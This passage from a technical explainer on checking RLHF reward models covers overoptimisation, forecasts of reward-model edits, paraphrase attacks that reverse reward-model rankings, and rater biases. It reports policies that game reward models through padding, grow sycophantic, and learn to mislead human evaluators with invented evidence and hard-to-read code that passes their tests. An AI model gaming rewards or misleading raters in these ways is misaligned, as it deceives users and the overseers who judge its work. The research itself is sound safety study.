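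No statistical measure of fit has been shown to predict the quality of a trained policy better than accuracy does, but most haven't been tried. None of these experiments used residual patterns, unanimity or cyclic triads as predictors. An analyst could start without training anything, since Frick and colleagues have released their votes and published the nine policies' scores. For example, the analyst could calculate how much each of the nine reward models overrates long answers and compare the results with the scores. With only nine points, a correlation would have to be above about 0.67 or below about -0.67 to be significant at the 5% level.

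*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) instead predicts the policy itself, using the formula for the best policy. If a new reward is the average of two old ones, the formula implies that the new policy's log-probabilities are the average of the old policies' log-probabilities, apart from a constant for each prompt. A developer who already has the old policies can combine them and sample responses without any new training.

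For other rewards, Hamidieh and colleagues fit the mixture by regression and check it on held-out responses. The share of variation it explains, which they call coverage, indicates in advance how closely the predicted policy is likely to resemble the trained one. In their experiments, mostly on very small language models, predictions for mixed rewards recovered most of the gain from real training. Coverage doesn't measure whether people will like either policy, but a developer could show the predicted policy's responses to raters before paying for the training run.

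## Do the checks still hold once a language model is trained against the reward?

A check on held-out comparisons tests the reward model only on the kinds of response those comparisons contain, but training moves the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. If such responses are rare in the held-out data, the reward model can pass a valid check, and training against it can still make the policy much worse.

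### An error in one response out of a hundred

Suppose a reference policy writes three kinds of response. The reward model scores ordinary and good responses correctly but overrates padded ones by 2.5.

| Response | Share before training | True reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Padded | 1% | −1 | 1.5 |

Of 1,000 held-out pairs from this policy, only about 20 contain exactly one padded response. The reward model predicts that the padded response will win about 16 of those 20, but it actually wins only about 5. The error lowers overall accuracy by about one percentage point and adds about as much to the expected calibration error, so an analyst would have to look at padded responses separately to find it.

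The formula for the best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\tau}$. A smaller $\tau$ reduces the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

| $\tau$ | Ordinary | Good | Padded | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89% | 10% | 1% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 74% | 23% | 4% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 0.57 | 0.29 |
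| 0.2 | 3% | 44% | 53% | 1.24 | −0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 6% | 94% | 1.47 | −0.87 |

At first the policy mostly learns to write good responses, and the true reward rises. Later it mostly learns to pad them, and the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward falls. This is called overoptimisation. The reward model and its result on the original held-out pairs are the same in every row.

### Measuring the decline

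Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in OpenAI's language models. Human votes on so many policies would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and optimised policies against those. The gold reward rose, peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold reward well:

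$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly it diminishes. In that setup, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but didn't raise the gold reward at a given distance.

They also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons hold up equally well under optimisation, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who relies on held-out checks. But all the reward models learned from the same gold model in the same way, so they probably had similar kinds of error.

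The effect of selecting high scores depends on the kind of error in them. If the reward model's score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting high scores would partly select for noise, but it would never lower the true reward. Gao and colleagues infer from the decline in true reward that the error must be of another kind. The padded responses do damage because their error is large, in the wrong direction, and concentrated where the scores are highest.

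The pattern persists with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies policies trained with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response. On difficult medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score used in training kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

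More comparisons postpone the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(K,\ \log M)}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows and $M$ is the number of comparisons. A developer should therefore let $K$ grow only with the logarithm of $M$. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 justifies about 57% more divergence and raises the attainable gain by about 25%.

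They tested the dependence on $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula fitted the peak gold reward closely, although plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. They used best-of-n sampling and reweighted sampled responses, but did not train any policies. Every label came from a single gold score per response, so the law doesn't cover raters whose choices no set of scores can describe.

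### How small does the error have to be?

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula for the damage. They define the preference residual as the reward model's score minus the gold reward:

$$N(x,y) = r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)$$

This is an error in a score, unlike the residuals of earlier sections, which were errors in predicting a vote. Let $\pi^*$ now stand for the best policy under the gold reward. Dividing the formula for one best policy by the formula for the other shows that training on the reward model instead gives

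$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi^*(y \mid x)\; e^{N(x,y)/\tau}$$

In the example with $\tau = 0.2$, the best policy under the true reward would write a padded response about four times in a million. The error of 2.5 multiplies the odds of padding by $e^{12.5}$, or about 268,000, which raises the share of padded responses to 53%.

The loss in gold reward is then

$$-\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}\!\left(r^*,\ \frac{e^{N/\tau}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[e^{N/\tau}]}\right)$$

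which is a rearrangement of the formula in the paper. The loss is large when the most overrated responses are bad ones, and it is zero when the preference residual is unrelated to quality among the responses that the ideal policy would write. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the loss as growing exponentially as $\tau$ shrinks. That is true of the weight on an overrated response, but the loss itself levels off, since it can't exceed the range of the gold reward.

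They also prove that a small enough error does guarantee a small loss. If all the scores and gold rewards lie between $-m$ and $m$, the loss is at most

$$\frac{e^{2m/\tau}}{\tau} \times \text{SD}(r^*) \times \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[N^2]}$$

where SD is the standard deviation of the gold reward over the reference policy's responses. The guarantee is real but nearly useless in practice. In the example, with $m = 1.5$ and $\tau = 0.2$, the fraction at the front is about 16 million. To guarantee a loss below 0.1, the typical error would have to be below 0.00000002. It is actually 0.25.

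No fixed level of error on the original data is low enough for every case, as a short calculation shows. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the reference policy's responses are bad, and the reward model gives those a score of $s$ and everything else a score of zero. The best policy will write bad responses more than half of the time if

$$s > \tau \ln(1/\varepsilon)$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, a score of 0.46 is enough when 1% of responses are bad, and 1.38 is enough when one in a million is. Rarer bad responses contribute less to the average error, but the required score only triples when they become 10,000 times rarer. If one response in a million is bad, a held-out set of 10,000 pairs has about a 2% chance of containing any bad responses.

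The calculation assumes that the reference policy can produce the bad response and that training gets close to the best policy. A real training run might sample only 100,000 responses and never produce a one-in-a-million bad response, unless training on more common responses gradually makes it more likely.

When overrated responses are uncommon but not that rare, a developer can estimate their effect without training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gain in any measure of quality $q$ from training on a reward $r$ is

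$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\!\left(q,\ \frac{e^{r/\tau}}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\tau}]}\right)$$

The developer samples responses from the reference policy, scores them with both the reward model and a more trusted measure, and computes the estimate for each prompt. In experiments that used the same reward for training and judging, the estimate usually stabilised with fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt, but needed more when $\tau$ was small. Policies trained with PPO and direct preference optimisation gained substantially less reward than the formula allows at the same KL divergence, so the estimate describes an ideal training algorithm better than a real one.

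### Forecasting the effect of a change to the reward model

When training has barely begun, the exponential in the last formula is close to a straight line, and the gain is roughly proportional to the ordinary covariance between $q$ and $r$. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, turned this approximation into a forecast and tested it. Developers often edit a reward model, for instance by retraining it on better data, and learn only after a training run whether the edit helped. The forecast for a feature of the responses, such as the number of list items, is

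$$\Delta s \approx \kappa\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\mathrm{Cov}_x(f, \Delta r)\,\big]$$

Here $f$ is the amount of the feature in a response, $\Delta r$ is the new reward minus the old one, and $\Delta s$ is the change in the feature's average amount in the policy's responses. The covariance is computed over several responses to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. The coefficient $\kappa$ depends on how long and how fast the policy trains.

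For example, one prompt might have four responses, two with no list items and two with ten. If the edit raises the reward by 0.5 only for the responses with lists, the covariance between the number of list items and the change in reward is 1.25, and the policy should write more lists. If the edit raises all four rewards by 0.5, the covariance is zero, and the policy should not change.

To test the forecast, the researchers needed edits with known effects. They chose four features: headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of external resources. For each feature, they took about 600 responses and paired each with a copy that had the feature removed. They then retrained the reward model on these pairs, with labels that either raised or lowered the reward for the feature. Testing every combination of raised and lowered rewards for the four features would take 16 reward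 models. They used a standard half-size design with eight, in which the settings for three features determine the setting for the fourth.

Retraining can change a reward model in unintended ways, so they also trained a placebo model on the same pairs in the same order, using the original reward model's own predictions as labels. Any difference between a treated model and the placebo then comes from the labels.

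They continued training six policies with each of the nine reward models, for a total of 54 runs of 200 steps each. Before the first run, they sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from each policy, computed every forecast and fixed the analysis plan. Under two of the eight edits, many responses grew until they hit the length limit, so they excluded those edits from the main analysis, as the plan required. The remaining six edits and four features give 24 changes to predict. For 20 of these changes, the forecast had the same sign for all six policies, and all 20 went in the predicted direction.

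The forecast also explained 82% of the size of the changes in headers, list markers and length, measured against a prediction of no change. An alternative forecast measures how much the reward drops when a feature is deleted and works out the policy's response from that. It got the same 20 directions right but explained only 50% of the size of the changes. Almost all of the difference came from length, where the covariance forecast explained 84% and the alternative 7%. An edit that rewards headers also rewards the longer responses that tend to contain them, and the covariance captures this effect even when nobody has listed length as a target.

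The 82% is somewhat inflated because the researchers fitted $\kappa$ for each feature to the same runs. They then kept those values fixed and forecast the effect of replacing the reward model with one of three better ones, as a developer might. The forecast explained 66% of the changes, which is a fairer estimate of how well it predicts their sizes.

### Thirty steps and two hundred

Wang and colleagues used the same formula to forecast quality by replacing the feature with the gap between the reward model's score and a gold reward, the average score from two stronger reward models. They then ranked the six edits by how much each should widen the gap.

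| Runs | Rank correlation, steps 20–30 | Rank correlation, steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.94 | −0.77 |
| Repeat with rewards on an equal scale | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| Repeat with another training algorithm, GRPO | 0.89 | −0.83 |

In the main experiment, the forecast of how the edits would rank early in training put only one pair of neighbouring edits in the wrong order. By step 200 the ranking had reversed. The observed ranking at step 25 was just as misleading, so a developer who tried each edit in a short training run would also have chosen badly. Measures that predict early training well may be of little use for predicting the final result.

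The three real replacements kept their predicted order until step 200. This is better news for developers, who replace reward models more often than they change the value of headers. However, three items would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. The formula also ranked 13 earlier modifications, such as length penalties, almost perfectly by their effect on the gap (correlation 0.97 at step 100), but Wang and colleagues already knew those outcomes when they designed it. The correlation was only 0.40 for the gold reward itself. A modification can narrow the gap by lowering the reward model's score without improving the responses.

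The reversal seems to depend on how far the policy moves. The policy moved furthest after edits that made headers less valuable, and those edits also tended to widen the gap most by the end. In a later experiment, the researchers recalculated the covariance after 400 steps. Where an edit had lowered the value of formatting, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled under a strong KL penalty and changed sign under a weaker one. The forecast was accurate for the starting policy, but by then the policy was writing different responses.

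All of these results come from one small language model (1.7 billion parameters), and the analyses of the reversal were exploratory. The gold reward also came from reward models, which may share the biases of the one being tested.

### Repeating the check during training

Wang and colleagues recommend recalculating the forecast as training goes on. Their procedure needs no human votes:

1. Sample about 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts from the current policy.
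2. Score them with the current reward model and with the proposed one, on the scales that training will use.
3. For each feature of interest, compute the covariance with the difference in reward within each prompt, and average over prompts.
4. Do the same for the best available measure of quality.
5. Use the signs to forecast directions. To forecast sizes, fit $\kappa$ to an earlier edit of the same system.
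6. During training, track the KL divergence from the starting policy.
7. At a checkpoint, repeat steps 1 to 3 with new responses. If a covariance has changed a lot, the original forecast is out of date.

A developer can repeat the residual and calibration checks at the same checkpoints, but they need new votes, and how well they detect errors depends on which responses the raters compare. In the example with padded responses, if a developer trains with $\tau = 0.2$ and compares pairs from the new policy, half of the pairs contain exactly one padded response. The error affected only 2% of the original comparisons, but it is now easy to detect. With $\tau = 0.1$, however, 94% of the new responses are padded, so most pairs contain two of them and only 12% contain exactly one. This makes the check weaker than at $\tau = 0.2$, although the damage is worse. Comparing each new response with one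 from the reference policy solves this, because 93% of those pairs contain exactly one padded response.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a related result about correcting a reward model with new labels and then training a policy on the corrected version. How far the policy falls short of one trained on the true reward depends on how accurate the correction is on the labelled responses, and on how well those responses cover the range of policies from the one the developer will get to the one the true reward would produce. The developer therefore needs labels on good responses that the current policy has stopped writing, as well as on those it writes most often.

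The prompts the policy will face may also differ from those in the preference data, which *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) treats as a separate source of error. Collecting new votes on the old prompts would not reveal this error.

### Rewording the responses

A developer can also look for weaknesses before training the language model by altering responses that raters have already compared. If the changes keep the meaning, raters should still prefer the same response, so the developer can reuse their original votes. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses this idea to search for pairs where the changes reverse a reward model's ranking.

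The search starts from a pair that the reward model orders correctly. It calculates which words in each response the reward is most sensitive to, and GPT-4o rewrites the text at the top five positions without changing the meaning. These steps repeat until the worse response scores at least as high as the better one, up to a limit of 15 rounds. On Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, the search succeeded for 41.0% of pairs with Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, a leading reward model, and for 37.8% with a smaller model from the same series.

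These rates overstate how often ordinary rewording changes a verdict, because the search keeps going until it finds a failure. The two reward models also ordered only 62–64% of the original pairs correctly, so many of the score gaps were probably small and easy to reverse. But policy training also searches for higher scores, so the result is more relevant than an average over random paraphrases would be. If two wordings of the same answer were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 0.5, a policy trained with $\tau = 0.1$ would use the higher-scoring one about 150 times as often.

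The researchers' second method is less convincing. They added a sentence such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to the worse response and a warning that the content may be harmful or misleading to the better one. This reversed the verdict in 36.0% and 33.1% of pairs. They treat these additions as preserving the meaning, but a rater might reasonably prefer the answer without the warning. A developer should ask raters to compare a sample of the altered pairs before counting reversals as errors.

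The study also trained a classifier to recognise altered pairs from the reward model's internal activity. For the larger Skywork model, the classifier was 94.6% accurate on paraphrases by GPT-4o but only 72.5% accurate on those by Claude. A detector trained on unusual text from one source may be less accurate on text from another, and a policy in training becomes a new source at every checkpoint.

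### Disagreement between reward models

Rewording produces responses close to the originals. To check entirely new responses, a developer can train several reward models, or reuse the ensembles that served earlier as approximate posteriors, and see where the models disagree. For each new response, the developer computes the gap between each model's score for it and that model's score for a reference response to the same prompt, then records the standard deviation of the gaps. If the standard deviation is typically 0.3 on held-out comparisons and 1.2 on the policy's new responses, the training data no longer determine the reward for the new responses, and the developer needs to collect votes on them.

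The method fails when the members make the same mistake. The error of member $j$ on a response has two parts:

$$r_j - r^* = b + e_j$$

where $b$ is the error that all the members share and $e_j$ is the member's own. Disagreement depends only on the $e_j$. If every member overrates padded responses by 2.5, they agree perfectly that padding is good.

Averaging the members' scores has the same limitation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as the number of members $n$ grows, a policy trained on the average approaches the policy that infinitely many members would give, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. That limiting policy is ideal if the members are right on average, but it favours whatever a shared bias favours. If the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging 25 members reduces it to 0.1, and with $\tau = 0.1$ an error of that size changes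 the odds between two responses by a factor of about 3. Averaging does not reduce the shared error of 2.5, which changes the odds by a factor of $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion.

The proof assumes that the ensemble's members are independent draws from one training procedure. The paper doesn't test the result with an experiment, but the result fits an earlier finding it cites, by Eisenstein and colleagues, that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models without eliminating it. Members usually start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same comparisons, so they are likely to share errors. Using different pretrained networks should help with errors that come from the network, but not with those that come from the data. For example, if answers that show expertise also tend to contain jargon in the comparisons, every member can learn to reward jargon.

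When the reward models in an ensemble disagree little on new responses, they may all be right or all be wrong in the same way. A developer with a limited budget for votes might spend part of it on the responses with the most disagreement, where the reward models are most likely to need correcting, and the rest on a random sample of the policy's responses, since only those votes can reveal errors that all the models share.

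## What errors can no comparison with human judgements reveal?

New votes can expose an error that every reward model in an ensemble makes, but only if the raters don't make it too. Suppose raters compare a correct answer with a wrong one that sounds more confident, and 70% of them choose the wrong one. A reward model that scores the wrong answer 0.85 higher predicts this 70% share. It is calibrated, its residuals show no pattern, and it passes a posterior predictive check. With $\tau = 0.1$, a policy that started equally likely to write either answer would, after training on this reward, write the wrong one almost 5,000 times as often as the correct one.

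### Choices are observed and values are not

Steinhardt (2017), in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, explains why a model that predicts well can still be wrong about quantities that never appear in the data. Machine learning is very good at predicting quantities that do appear, such as choices. But the developer of a reward model wants to know how much each response is worth to people, which is never observed. Fitting the choices well will usually recover that worth if the model assumes the right link between worth and choice. Otherwise, the fitted "reward" need not match anything people value.

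Steinhardt's example is a model of which drinks people buy. People prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data don't include the temperature. The model may then attribute the effect of temperature to something that happened to vary with it, give less certain estimates of everyone's tastes, or assign the drinks more similar values so that chance can explain the purchases. It can still predict sales well on similar days even though its estimates of what people like are wrong.

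Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the argument to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from records of what they do. Researchers in this field often assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose action $a$ with probability

$$P(a) \propto e^{\beta Q(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is how well things go for the person after they take action $a$, and $\beta$ is how reliably they pick the better action. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model with a score gap of $\beta\,(Q_A - Q_B)$. Fitting a reward model is therefore a simple case of inverse reinforcement learning, in which every action is a choice between two responses.

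In one of their examples, Alice has nine days to write a paper. The work is tedious, with a disutility of 1, and she puts it off until the last day. A fully rational person would either write the paper on day one or never write it, since waiting gains nothing. An algorithm that assumes noisy rationality therefore treats each day of waiting as evidence that the paper is worth less than 1 to her. After six days, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper.

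But Alice may care a lot and give too much weight to the present. Suppose the paper is worth 5 to her, and she counts everything after today at half its value. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5 = 1.5 to her, while working tomorrow seems to be worth half of 5 − 1, or 2. She therefore plans to start tomorrow, and makes the same plan every day until the last day. Steinhardt and Evans also fitted a model that allows for this discounting, and it never became confident that Alice didn't care. The rational model predicts her behaviour correctly on eight of the nine days.

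In their other example, someone spends 99 days on a dull task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys dull work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could reach 100%, but if small flaws make it wrong on two days, it scores 98% and ranks below the first model. An assistant built on the first model would then find this person more dull work.

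Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that the right explanation should also predict finer details, such as how the person goes about the task. They call the objection reasonable, but note that in language modelling, simple models that treated text as a chain of words predicted better than the models with grammatical trees that linguists' theory favoured. They suggest focusing on the predictions most closely tied to what the person values, which here are those about day 100. A developer would have to know which predictions those are. Preference data also rarely include the equivalent of day 100, because a rater chooses between two answers within minutes and nobody records whether the advice worked.

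### Many values fit the same choices

The discounting model learned Alice's values and her decision rule together, but behaviour alone isn't enough to separate the two. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, for any behaviour and any set of values, some decision rule turns those values into that behaviour. The proof is trivial, because the rule can ignore the values and prescribe the behaviour.

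Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations, the usual scientific way to deal with such excess freedom, doesn't help here. If a rule $p$ and a reward $R$ explain someone's behaviour, then so does the reward $-R$ combined with a rule that produces from $-R$ the same behaviour that $p$ produces from $R$. The reversed explanation needs only a couple of extra minus signs. Some absurd explanations, such as that the person values nothing and acts as they do regardless, are probably simpler than the sensible one. These claims depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity, and Armstrong and Mindermann describe their argument that the claims hold for reasonable languages as semi-formal.

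In the Bradley–Terry model, reversing every score and also assuming that raters tend to choose the lower-scoring response leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Nobody believes that raters want the opposite of what they choose, so this alone shouldn't worry a developer. Less extreme cases are more troubling. Suppose response A gets 70% of the votes against B, and its style may make it more persuasive than its content deserves:

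| Explanation | True advantage of A | Effect of A's style | Log-odds for A | Votes for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 70% |
| A is only more persuasive | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 70% |
| A is worse but very persuasive | −1 | 1.85 | 0.85 | 70% |

Every check of fit gives all three explanations the same result, however many votes the developer collects on this pair. The preference model isn't misspecified as a description of the votes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the algorithm needs normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that observation can't supply them. They add that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

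### Which mistakes about raters are harmless?

Some wrong assumptions about raters do no damage. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which ones, for a learner with unlimited data. A person with true reward $R^*$ acts by a rule $g$, while the learner assumes a rule $f$ and finds a reward $R_H$ for which

$$f(R_H) = g(R^*)$$

The learner reproduces the behaviour exactly, so no check of fit to that behaviour could detect any resulting error in the reward.

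If the person is Boltzmann-rational and the learner's only mistake is the value of $\beta$, the learned reward still ranks all policies correctly. In a reward model, this mistake multiplies every score gap by the same factor, and a developer can compensate by adjusting $\tau$.

A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality also finds the best policy whenever people take every action sometimes and the best action most often. Suppose three responses are truly worth 3, 2 and 0, and a rater picks the best one 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The learner scores the best response 2.1 above both of the others. It identifies the best response but treats the other two as equally good, which matters if the policy can rarely produce the best one.

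The guarantee fails when people most often choose something worse, as they do with the confident wrong answer. A learner that assumes people are perfectly rational has no guarantee if they are even slightly irrational.

Nearly all the usual rules are also sensitive to the discount rate, the factor that multiplies a reward's value to a person for each step of delay. Suppose someone with a rate of 0.99 gains 990 points on entering a room and loses 1,000 one step later. The discounted loss equals the gain, so the person is indifferent to the room. A learner that assumes a rate of 0.991 discounts the loss to 991 points, and must infer a nonexistent reward of 1 point to explain the indifference. If the gain and loss were a thousand times larger, this false reward would be 1,000 points.

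In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a nearly correct discount rate need not give a nearly correct reward, although they had presumed in 2023 that it would. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. An arbitrarily small error in the discount rate, or in the assumed effects of a person's actions, can produce a distance of about 0.5. Under any rule by which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward, arbitrarily small changes in the observed behaviour can push the distance almost to 1.

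These are worst cases, and the last one is less alarming for reward models than it sounds. Raters choose A over B 50.25% of the time if A is better by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if it is worse by 0.01, so opposite rankings can produce almost identical behaviour. But with $\tau = 0.1$, the odds of A over B in the two resulting policies differ by a factor of only 1.2. Best-of-n sampling is more vulnerable because it uses only the order of the scores. The 2024 paper acknowledges that ruling out some rewards in advance might also avoid some of the negative results.

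Raters comparing two answers may give too much weight to the present, even though the comparison involves no explicit discount rate. For example, they may prefer a finished essay to guidance that would teach a student to write one.

### Biases that raters share

Sycophancy is a likely example of a shared bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues, who analysed human preference data and found that raters are more likely to prefer responses that match the user's views. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models favoured sycophantic answers slightly less than the raters did, so comparing the two did not show any excess sycophancy in the models.

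Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how training on such a preference changes the policy. They prove that, on prompts where the user holds a false belief, light training makes the policy agree more often if agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones. Under heavier training the highest scores count for more, so a few agreeing responses with very high scores can be enough to increase agreement.

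Suppose a policy endorses a false belief 20% of the time, and 60% of raters prefer the endorsement to a correction. The reward model scores the endorsement 0.4 higher. With $\tau = 0.1$, the best policy endorses the belief 93% of the time, even though the reward model predicts the raters' preferences accurately. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, agreeing responses often scored higher, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried. They propose penalising agreement just enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level, which requires someone to decide which of the users' beliefs are false.

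Length is harder to classify. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer responses in the data. Raters may be mistaking length for quality, or they may like detail. Either would produce the same votes, so a developer who corrects for length is judging which explanation is right.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) makes such a judgement explicit. The study used an AI judge, Google's Gemma, guided by the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and then fitted a reward as a weighted sum of scores on a list of behaviours. Sycophancy received a positive weight, although the constitution explicitly discourages it. The researchers also fitted a version in which undesirable behaviours can't have positive weights and desirable ones can't have negative weights.

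The constraint is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call for. It can't improve the fit to the training labels and will usually worsen it. A developer who picked the version that better predicts the judge would probably keep the sycophantic one.

### Raters who are misled

Raters can also prefer a wrong answer because its argument has convinced them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this on tasks with known answers. In the reading task, 35 people recruited online had three minutes to judge an answer on a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and could refer to the passage. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

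The researchers compared language models before and after RLHF. Correctness barely changed, but raters approved of the outputs more often. The table also shows how often raters accepted wrong outputs.

| Task | Source of the reward in training | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Model of Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
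| Reading | Model of judgements on this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | Two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training the language model with the task-specific reward model raised the raters' overall error rate on the reading task from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The trained language model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers and supported them with internally consistent arguments. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests the raters wrote.

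However, the training had serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The language model received only about the first 482 tokens, which GPT-4o judged too little to determine the answer in 86–88% of cases. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and could earn reward mainly by sounding correct.

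Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model and a newer language model, and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the language model was exploiting the reward model. In another run, they kept the newer language model but again hid the passage from the reward model and cut it short for the language model. Accuracy hardly improved, but it no longer fell while the reward rose. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

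The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about how often normal RLHF produces misleading models. It is better evidence about raters, who did have the passage and still accepted many more wrong answers when the arguments improved. A reward model trained on their judgements would learn to reward those arguments.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that after RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of responses the top rating, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and technically true but misleading statements all became more common on a shopping benchmark.

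Asking raters to explain their choices may not expose such errors. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and then justified each choice on a separate page. In 200 cases, the page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to object in 91% of those cases, and often praised the rejected response for qualities it didn't have. Some participants may have noticed without saying so, since 40% showed some awareness of the swaps. The experiment also doesn't show that their original choices were wrong. But because people so readily justified choices they hadn't made, developers can't rely on such explanations to tell whether a rater considered a choice carefully or was swayed by a confident style.

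### Low rationality as a warning

Robotics researchers have proposed a warning sign that doesn't require knowing the person's true goal. They estimate $\beta$ together with the goal, and treat a low value as a sign that the list of possible goals is incomplete. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) therefore treats $\beta$ as "model confidence" rather than a measure of the person's rationality. When a pedestrian moves in ways that no known destination explains, the robot lowers its estimate of $\beta$ and plans more cautiously.

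Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extend this to what people want a robot to do. In their example, someone pushes a robot arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but none of the goals in the robot's software involves distance to the table. The push looks almost random under every available goal, so $\beta$ is low for all of them. A standard method would instead choose the wrong goal that fitted best.

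A reward model's scores have no fixed scale, so one overall value of $\beta$ means little. But a developer can hold the scores fixed and estimate $\beta$ separately for each type of prompt. Each estimate is the slope $s$ in the earlier regression on held-out votes, fitted to one type of prompt. In the example where the model predicts 70% for everything, $\beta$ would be about 2.6 for factual questions and zero for poems. A low value could mean that the raters are inconsistent or that they differ in taste. If the raters agree and $\beta$ is still low, the reward model is probably missing something they care about.

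This sign can't reveal a shared bias that the network can learn. If raters consistently prefer confident wrong answers, they will appear highly rational when judged by a reward model that gives confidence a high score. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that a more expressive set of goals can explain a person's input even when the true goal isn't among them. They tested only small sets of goals, whereas reward models are among the most expressive models.

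The warning can also come late. In Alice's case, the model that assumed noisy rationality attributed her behaviour to a high level of noise only when she wrote the paper. Until then, it gave high probability to a wrong explanation.

### Changing the conditions

Steinhardt proposes judging inferred values by how well they predict behaviour in many different situations, including ones that didn't occur. He concedes that it is unclear how to train for this, because the data usually don't cover those situations. This is less of a problem for reward models than for economics, because a developer can create new situations by editing text.

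The three explanations for A's 70% share, for instance, predict different results if someone rewrites A and B in the same style. A should still get 70% of the votes if it is better, 50% if it was only more persuasive, and 27% if it is worse. To check for sycophancy, the developer can delete the user's opinion from the prompt and have new raters compare the same two answers. A reward model that correctly predicts the votes under both conditions has at least learned what the votes depend on.

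This approach can detect any bias that a developer can switch on and off, but not one that is present in every version, such as a belief that all the raters hold. It also doesn't establish which condition shows what people really value. If the user's opinion changes the votes, the cause may be flattery, or the opinion may have made one answer more relevant. No number of such experiments could rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation, so the developer still has to assume something about which choices are mistakes.

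### Better raters and known answers

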